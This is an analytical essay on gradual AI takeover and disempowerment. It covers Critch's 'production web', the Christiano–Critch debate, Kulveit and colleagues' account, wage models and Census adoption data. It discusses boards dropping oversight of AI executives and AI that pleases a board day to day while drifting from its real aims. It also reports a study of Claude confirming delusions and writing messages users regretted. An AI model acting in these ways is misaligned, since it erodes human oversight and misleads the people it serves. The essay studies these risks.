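According to the official investigation by two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm started selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at 2:32 in the afternoon. It used a program that set the pace of selling at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In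 one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Other analysts dispute how much that order mattered, but the feedback between the programs did not require anyone to plan a crash.

At 2:45 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, and by about 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier levels. The pause worked partly because one exchange could stop everyone at once, and five seconds without trading did no harm. Critch's production web has no single point from which it can be stopped, and in its later stages a pause would interrupt people's supply of food and electricity.

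The regulators took much longer than the market did. Five weeks after the crash, they approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A more complete system of price limits began operating in April 2013, almost three years after the crash. In version 1d, five weeks would be soon enough to act while only a handful of DAOs existed, but three years would be too late. The need for new rules would also be less obvious than it was after the crash, because the DAOs bring free houses and rising profits.

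### Why obedient machines would ruin their owners

Christiano asked in the comments on Critch's essay why the shareholders do so badly. He argued that a firm whose AI faithfully served its owners would automate, trade and invest as hard as any rival, and could then give the owners the proceeds. Competition makes firms produce, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the results. If food or oxygen ran short, the firm's AI would try as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories.

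Critch answered with the example of a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's decisions. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

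He also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating "almost perfect" as "perfect". If each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that a million independent decisions are all acceptable is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44. This is most worrying if a single mistake can't be undone, but a company can recover from most bad decisions.

Christiano was not persuaded. He sees an AI that keeps a board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment. On that view, the production web would be a story about badly aligned AI, and better alignment could prevent it. An AI that reliably wanted what the board wanted would rarely need to meet with the board.

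Christiano added that looking after people costs too little to make an investor lose out to competitors. He estimated that if investors on average save 99 per cent of their income, and one saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs, that investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about a third. That much growth takes more than 300 years at 3 per cent a year, or about 13 years if output doubles annually. Faster growth brings the loss sooner, but the investor still keeps about half or more of the original share.

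That calculation includes the money spent on people but not the time spent waiting for them. One commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much work the board's check-ins would involve. A two-day review barely slows a company that makes a few large decisions a month. If AI lets the company do 100 days' worth of business in one day, the same review holds up the equivalent of 200 days of business. Christiano seems right that the resulting behaviour is misaligned, but Critch has identified a reason why owners might choose it knowingly, and that reason gets stronger as firms become faster relative to people.

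The boards might also get help reaching an agreement. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people with well-aligned AI could ask it to work out how to cooperate. Carl Shulman thought that governments would intervene first. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of the world's output of over $130 trillion. He thought these governments were few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept some losses, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were going to die. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

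Critch replied that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

### How many chances people would have to miss

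Another commenter argued that the slow versions require people to fail at coordination repeatedly, because the companies spread for years while people have both reasons and opportunities to shut them down. The commenter could find no exact precedent for such a failure, though the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close. The fast version requires much less incompetence because people hardly have time to respond.

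Suppose people get one opportunity a year to stop the process and have an 80 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that they miss every opportunity is 64 per cent over two years but only about 1 per cent over twenty. This calculation assumes that the years are independent, but in Critch's story the same causes keep operating. The companies gain money and allies, people become more dependent on them, and countries that regulate strictly lose ground. People who miss the first five opportunities may therefore be more likely to miss the sixth.

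*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared this story with other accounts of how AI could take control. Sammy Martin later argued that slow scenarios depend on assuming an ineffective response rather than very rapid technical progress, and that the production web needs especially strong economic pressure to explain why people keep going despite obvious warnings. He contrasted nuclear weapons, which governments have handled carefully since 1945 because the danger to themselves was clear and immediate, with fossil fuels, which they kept burning after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s because the benefits came early and the damage came later and fell on everybody. The production web looks much more like the fossil fuel case, at least until shortages begin.

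If the commenter is right, a slower takeoff makes the production web less likely. But the commenter thought the difference would be fairly small, and much smaller than for stories about a single rogue system. Slowing AI down would then make failures like the one Critch describes a larger share of the remaining danger.

### Critch's dates from 2024

In 2024 Critch gave years for a similar process, which he called "industrial dehumanization". He thought developers would most likely build AGI before the end of 2029. He gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first such systems and die out as a result. If they avoided that, they could still hand over the economy industry by industry until it could run without them, and he put the additional chance of extinction by this route at 50 per cent.

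He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and in those cases he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. On this timetable, people have at most about a decade after AGI arrives to keep control of the economy, and roughly another decade passes before the last people die. These are personal forecasts, and he offered no model for checking the dates.

His explanation had also changed since 2021. He still thought competition mattered, but he now gave a large role to people who accept AI as humanity's successor. He expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the change willingly and to gain power from it until machines replaced them too. This partly answers Christiano's question about obedient machines, because an AI can serve such an owner faithfully and still help cause human extinction.

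A commenter replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold the great majority of economic and political power. They might not agree that extinction is coming or have a policy that would prevent it, but AI could help with both. If people lose control over many years after AGI arrives, they would have time to use that help. On Critch's dates, they would have to start almost immediately, before most of the industries they need to protect had changed hands.

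## How institutions stop depending on people, and how long that takes

The companies in Critch's production web stop needing people, first as workers and eventually as customers. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and cultures. In their account, people lose influence over all three, and each loss makes it harder to keep control of the others.

### Why institutions serve people at all

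People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that "implicit alignment", the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need them, may matter even more. Its importance is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

The American economy depends heavily on people as workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee to earn money, and the customer can buy it mainly because someone pays for their work too. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gave companies a reason to serve them.

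Governments rely on people for taxes, staff and soldiers. A country that needs a skilled workforce has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. AI could supply the revenue and do the work of the officials and security forces.

Culture depends on people more loosely. Ideas and customs need people to pass them on, and a custom that badly weakens a community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. This limits how harmful a lasting custom can be. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on would not need a surviving community of believers.

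### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a well-run government may not be able to rein in an economy that no longer serves people, because the links between institutions can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes, and companies with highly profitable AI could do the same.

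Fixing a problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI profits to pay everybody an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government that gains the power to protect people from AI propaganda also gains power over what they read.

Links between the economy, the state and culture affect the timing. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the three may go wrong at different rates, and that whoever gains influence in one will have reasons to use it in the others. If companies can buy political influence, politics may change much sooner than it would have by itself.

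### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be wealthy but have less and less control over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but the cultures have little influence within the states that surround them.

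People's spending can rise even as their share of the economy falls. In a rough calculation, output starts at 100 and people spend 70. If output grows tenfold and their share of spending falls from 70 to 14 per cent, they spend 140. That is twice as much as before, but the other 86 per cent of the economy now serves something else. Their spending drops below its original level only if their share falls below 7 per cent.

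This assumes that prices stay the same. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people on the same income could become unable to afford enough food, even while entertainment became almost free. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that served only human customers. Relative disempowerment could therefore become irreversible while living standards were still rising.

### How short "gradual" could be

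Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of influence gradual if it happens without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, however many years it takes. They say that economies, states and cultures "can change radically in a matter of years", and they mention seized property, revoked rights and ideologies that led to genocide. But those societies still depended on people, which limited how long the societies could fail them. The examples are therefore good evidence that people can lose their rights quickly, but weaker evidence about how quickly a society could stop depending on people.

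Culture might change faster than people's defences can adapt, partly because AI could test far more versions of a message and keep those that best exploit people's biases. AI could also displace customs that came to balance competing interests over centuries.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the word "gradual" to the "slow" in "slow takeoff". Disempowerment is gradual compared with an overnight takeover, but he doesn't expect it to take many years. He reports that the writer Benjamin Todd suggested 5 to 10 years, but Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

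Mowshowitz also quotes Davidad, an AI safety researcher, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away. He put human extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult. Davidad's figures are forecasts of dates, counted from when he wrote, while Todd's is a duration. None of these figures comes with a calculation. On all of these estimates, people could lose control long before they die.

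### Wages could collapse before machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain more precisely how people could lose economic leverage. They treat work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. Production needs tasks of every kind, so people's work stays valuable as long as there are important tasks that only they can do.

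Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. Investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human work scarcer relative to everything else. Wages rise or fall depending on whether automation outpaces investment.

With the settings that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, the wage is

*w* = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]²

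where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the amount of capital per worker. The formula holds until Φ reaches *K*/(*K* + 1). The simulations start with Φ at about 0.61 and *K* at 4.6. This table shows what happens if Φ rises and *K* stays the same, with output and wages starting at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
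| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 75% | 127 | 65 | 34% |
| 82% | 131 | 36 | 18% |

In the last row, machines still can't do 18 per cent of the tasks, but there are more than enough people to do them. The extra people have to compete with machines for other work, so everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

The full simulations also let capital grow, which delays the fall in wages. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the end. When it takes 5 years, they collapse after about 3. Korinek and Suh chose 5 and 20 years to match AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive, so the model doesn't predict how long automation will take. It is useful because it shows that workers can lose most of their bargaining power well before machines can do everything.

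A wage collapse need not be permanent. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.

Faster automation can also cause a wage collapse that would not happen at a slower pace. In one version of the model, some tasks always remain for people, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With the same settings, wages keep growing in the long run if that fraction is below 18 per cent, and collapse if it is higher. At 1 per cent a year, wages grow by about 2 per cent.

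Slow automation can also hurt workers. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of all income. Even at the slow pace, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

In the main model, a single household owns all the machines, so it gets richer when wages fall. In a real economy, people without shares or government support would lose their income. Owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

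### Taxes, oil money and the power to refuse

The sources of tax revenue would change soon after wages did. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If wages fall by 64 per cent, as in the table, and the government makes up the shortfall by taxing AI profits, taxes on wages would provide only about 25 per cent of its revenue. That could happen within a year or so of the fall in wages.

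The political effects are harder to date. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose governments live largely on outside income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But the argument includes no dates, and the history of oil states is mixed.

Oil prices roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, which transformed exporters' budgets within months. Political change followed no fixed schedule. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946 and elected its first National Assembly in 1963. The emir suspended the assembly in 1976. Norway began producing oil in 1971 and remained a democracy. Oil money can quickly reduce a government's dependence on taxpayers, but existing institutions seem to strongly influence what the government does next.

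Oil states are also an incomplete comparison because they still need human officials and soldiers. A state that could replace those people with AI would be less dependent on its population than any oil state has been.

Mowshowitz doubts that the link between paying taxes and having political influence is crucial. He thinks what influence ordinary people have comes largely from what they could do if the government ignored them, including striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work. If he is right, a change in tax revenue would not be enough to end that influence. People would keep some leverage until machines could also run essential services and put down a revolt, which would partly require robots.

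### Which of the slow changes are necessary

How quickly people lose influence depends heavily on the channel. The speeds in this table are rough judgements, except for the wage figure.

| Channel | Likely pace | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and consumer spending | About 3 years in Korinek and Suh's fast case | Companies need people less |
| Tax revenue | A year or so after wages | Governments need taxpayers less |
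| Officials, police and soldiers | Years, or longer where the work is physical | People lose the power to refuse or rebel |
| Human skills | Decades | It becomes harder to go back |
| Habits of political participation | A generation or more | Fewer people expect to have a say |
| Cultural defences | Years to generations | Harmful ideas meet less resistance |

Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in skills to fall early. If students and employers think that AI will soon do a job, they have little reason to spend years on training for it, even if AI can't do it yet. As with the closed medical schools, though, existing skills would fade slowly. If careers last 40 years, workers are spread evenly across all ages, and nobody new enters a profession, only an eighth of its members will have retired after 5 years and half after 20.

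The argument holds even if people keep those skills, because a skilled accountant has no bargaining power if software does the same work for almost nothing. Losing the skills matters more for whether people can reverse the change. In that respect, a fast failure is less dangerous than a slow one, because more people would still know how to run things when they realised what had happened. They would also need working equipment and somebody to organise them.

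Political habits probably change more slowly than skills. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies "after two generations". That is evidence about how long such institutions take to build, but their examples of revoked rights suggest that destroying them can be much quicker.

People could also lose political influence while still voting as often as before, if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to draft those laws and to interpret existing ones. This doesn't require a generation of political apathy. If it happened quickly, though, people would still expect to be in charge and might vote to take back control, especially if AI advisers that served them well warned them in time.

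Some parts of culture change quickly and others slowly. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Screenshots of its conversations spread online and became part of the text that developers use to train other models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, which a different company released in July 2024. The character had spread between unrelated systems in about a year and a half, with little harm. Competition between communities takes a long time to eliminate a destructive custom, so it would offer little protection during a change that lasts only a few years, with or without AI.

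The fast channels therefore seem to be enough for institutions to stop depending on people, provided AI can replace officials and security forces as well as office workers. The slow channels help make the loss permanent. If everything happened in five years, something else would have to prevent people from reversing it, such as an automated police force or dependence on systems that nobody could safely switch off.

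### When the damage accumulates until something breaks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to catastrophe, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a triggering event. Institutions could keep running smoothly, and even become more efficient, while they stopped serving people.

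Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment have built up together. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, mostly since the late 2020s. If that took twelve years, about 4 per cent of the remaining jobs disappeared each year. The story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls the time axis of the accompanying diagram "purely illustrative".

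The diagram includes partial recoveries between shocks, which make the outcome depend on how quickly the shocks come. Suppose each shock destroys 10 points of a society's resilience, which starts at 100, and the society can rebuild 5 points a year. With one shock every two years, it recovers completely each time. With one shock a year, it loses half its resilience in ten years, and with two a year, it loses half in a little over three years. Faster change could therefore cause a collapse that the same shocks would not have caused over a longer period.

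The collapse can be much quicker than the build-up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the 2010 Flash Crash as an example, because the market had spent years moving to automated trading beforehand. The crash was easiest to prevent during those years, which are left out if only the crash is timed.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations with AI

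Researchers have begun to measure a more personal kind of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who can't navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation may be no worse at getting where they want to go.

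A conversation rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. It used an AI classifier to find conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions, passed moral judgement on people's partners or wrote personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

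Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written. These rates are probably underestimates, since people may never realise what happened or return to tell the chatbot.

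The study looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. One year of ratings is too little to estimate how fast society is changing.

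Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. Developers who train models to earn approval may therefore have little incentive to remove this potential. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to choose among Claude's answers, stronger selection did not reduce disempowering answers or substantially increase them.

Personal disempowerment could contribute to structural disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams produce work that is cheaper but reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values while people still work in them.

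But conversations with a chatbot can't show whether a company or government still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct signs, including the share of GDP that AI produces, the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes, and how complicated laws have become. Labour's share of income may also give earlier warning than wages. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, labour's share has fallen by almost a third by the time wages are down 17 per cent.

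## How fast firms and governments hand work to AI

All three stories require organisations to let AI make real decisions, such as whom to hire, what to buy and which benefit claims to pay. A company that uses a chatbot only to tidy its emails still depends on its staff. The pace of this handover is easier to study than most other steps, because economic historians have traced how earlier machines spread and the US Census Bureau now asks firms about AI every two weeks.

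### Half a century of electric motors

The best-known argument that firms will take decades to hand work to AI draws on the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison had a working electric lamp in 1879. Twenty years later, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power passed half in about 1919 and reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change from 1880 to 1930.

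Factory owners had good reason to delay switching to electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Replacing only the engine with a motor saved little. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. The factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others. But this usually meant building a new factory, and David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough. Power from utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new buildings.

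The benefits took decades to appear. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David and Wright also credit a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration ended, which gave employers a reason to organise work better.

Computers took about a quarter of a century to produce a productivity boom. Intel introduced its microprocessor around 1970, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The boom arrived in the 1990s. Pethokoukis (2023) explains in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that businesses had still been learning how to use computers, and that the inventions that made computers most useful, such as the web, came later.

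Both histories support long timelines, but they also show that a technology can spread for decades with little measurable effect and then transform an industry within ten years. Anyone tracking electrification by its effect on productivity would have had little warning of the transformation.

### Invention, application and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades because they depend on several processes that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products into ordinary use, along with the changes people and organisations make to take advantage of them.

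A benchmark score measures only invention. In slides on the essay, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later defence of the same view, lists some of the "speed limits" between a new ability and its economic impact. Developers have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. These would all slow the structural stories, which depend on the last stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect supervising AI to make up more and more of human work, so people would keep control of the tasks they hand over.

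*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, rejects the idea that worries about safety could delay the use of advanced AI for decades. Some evidence from small businesses supports the group. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, and 74 per cent of those who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees should use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But small businesses mostly use AI for tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping, and a hospital or a nuclear power station may be much more careful.

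*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. Both sides would expect slow early adoption, so seeing it can't settle the argument. They disagree about whether the limits on adoption speed are fixed features of society or whether AI can loosen them.

### Why it might take only years

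Electric motors were most useful in new factory buildings, but an AI system that could use a company's existing email, files and accounts, like a new employee working from home, would require much less reorganisation. Managers could give it one job at a time and leave the rest of the office as it was. Today's products only partly fit this description, since firms still spend a lot of effort connecting AI to company records and checking its work.

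New firms can skip even this, since a company that never had a call centre doesn't need to close one. It could take years to displace its older rivals, but they may automate sooner because of the threat. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 57 per cent of small businesses whose revenue grew in 2025 used AI frequently, compared with 29 per cent of those whose revenue stayed flat. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because a growing business has more money to spend on new tools.

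AI can also help with its own adoption. Electrification had to wait for people who knew how to design the new factories, but a coding agent can write much of the software that connects AI to a company's systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies and other organisations. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. But people still have to approve an agent's access to the payroll and renegotiate union contracts. About a fifth of respondents also said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

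### What the Census figures imply

The share of American employers that had recently used AI in any business function rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the nationally representative survey described in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as the technology becomes familiar, and slows again when few potential users remain. If *p* is the share of firms that have adopted, then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises by the same amount *r* every year. As adoption grew from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, this quantity rose by 0.25, from −1.52 to −1.27, so *r* is about 0.38 a year. Going from 10 to 90 per cent raises it by ln 81, or 4.39, which would take about 12 years at that rate.

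Later figures shorten this estimate. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the whole series, which rises from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. That makes *r* about 0.50 and the time from 10 to 90 per cent about 9 years. At that rate, half of American employers would be using AI by around the end of 2028, and 90 per cent by the middle of 2033. Between late July and early October, *r* was about 0.8, but ten weeks is too short a period to tell a real acceleration from sampling error.

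The Census Bureau previously asked a narrower question, whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The Economic Innovation Group reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, which also gives a rate of about 0.50.

Large companies are moving faster. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the survey results by firm size. AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent early in the year to 40.7 per cent in October. Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar rise in the use of agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Among companies with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, the share that had moved beyond pilots and begun "scaling" agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent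 in a year.

| What is spreading | Rise | Rate *r* per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power, 1899–1919 | 5% to 50% | 0.15 | 30 |
| AI in producing goods or services, early 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% | 0.5 | 9 |
| AI in any function, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.5 | 9 |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees, early 2026 to October 2026 | 30% to 40.7% | 0.7 | 6 |
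| Agents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 2025 to 2026 | 27% to 40% | 0.6 | 7 |

On these figures, AI is spreading three to five times as fast as electric motors did. The comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if it has used AI at all in the past two weeks, while the motors counted were already doing the work. The table leaves out smaller companies' use of agents, which stayed at 22 per cent in the McKinsey survey, so the formula gives a rate of zero.

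The rate can change quickly. In late November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described business adoption as flatlining, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. By October 2026, adoption had risen substantially at firms of every size. Since 19 October 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. But the first two results under the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, are close to the last one under the old.

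The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only half of them ever find a use for it, adoption would reach much less of the economy but finish sooner. The same data would then imply that adoption is already about half complete and that nine-tenths of the eventual users will have adopted AI by early 2030.

Firms' plans give some guidance to their AI use over the next few months. A paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which TechInformed summarises, found that firms in 2023 greatly overestimated how fast AI use would grow, but were more accurate by the end of 2025. Just over 20 per cent then expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did.

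### Using AI without delegating to it

Estimates of AI use vary widely with who is surveyed. In the Census data, about 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, but *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) notes that about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives they surveyed averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

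None of these figures shows how many decisions people have handed to AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, comes closer. Among the 18 per cent of firms that used AI around the turn of the year, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks. If the other 34 per cent all used it to replace at least some human work, they would make up about 6 per cent of all firms.

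If this kind of replacement also spreads at a rate of 0.5 a year, it would reach half of all firms in roughly five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. That is about two and a half years after ordinary use does. So the gap between using AI and delegating to it may be large today and still add only a few years. But replacement may not spread as fast as use. Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a firm that lets AI approve loans has to accept responsibility for the bad ones.

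Full delegation is still rare among small businesses. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey in which only 6 per cent of workers who used AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 per cent of owners used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Employment data may reveal a handover that managers don't report. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson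 and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

AI may not be the whole explanation. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. But the pattern fits what small businesses reported in the PYMNTS survey. They were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off because of AI, and skipped hires hurt people at the start of their careers most.

If 15 per cent of a firm's staff leave every year and it replaces none of them, it will be half its original size in a little over four years without dismissing anyone. A low number of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that firms will hand work to AI slowly.

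Managers have tended to expect AI to cut jobs sooner than it does. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. The share who had expected a reduction a year earlier was about twice the share who now reported one. Only 37 per cent said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profits, about the same as the year before, even though many more large companies were using agents.

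### Governments can hand over a decision all at once

The evidence on governments is thinner. In the McKinsey survey, the public and social sector was the least likely to have built software with coding agents instead of buying it, at 17 per cent, but only 71 people from that sector answered the question. Eleven American federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. In such counts, a tool that summarises documents and one that decides who gets a benefit each count as one use.

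Governments can also hand work to AI suddenly. Firms adopt AI through millions of separate decisions, but a country usually has one tax authority and one army, and a single order can change how either works. In October 2013 the state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Until August 2015 the state let MiDAS make many of the fraud findings without human review. It later re-examined about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. MiDAS was far less capable than today's AI, so poor reliability does not always stop a government from delegating.

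### Why a few sectors may matter more than the average

The main Census figure counts a bank and a two-person hairdresser equally. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms, and 20 of them run its payments, power grid and computing services. If those 20 hand all their decisions to AI and nobody else does, the survey figure for delegation will be 2 per cent. Yet the economy will have reached the milestone described as dependence in the first section, because switching the AI off would stop the whole economy.

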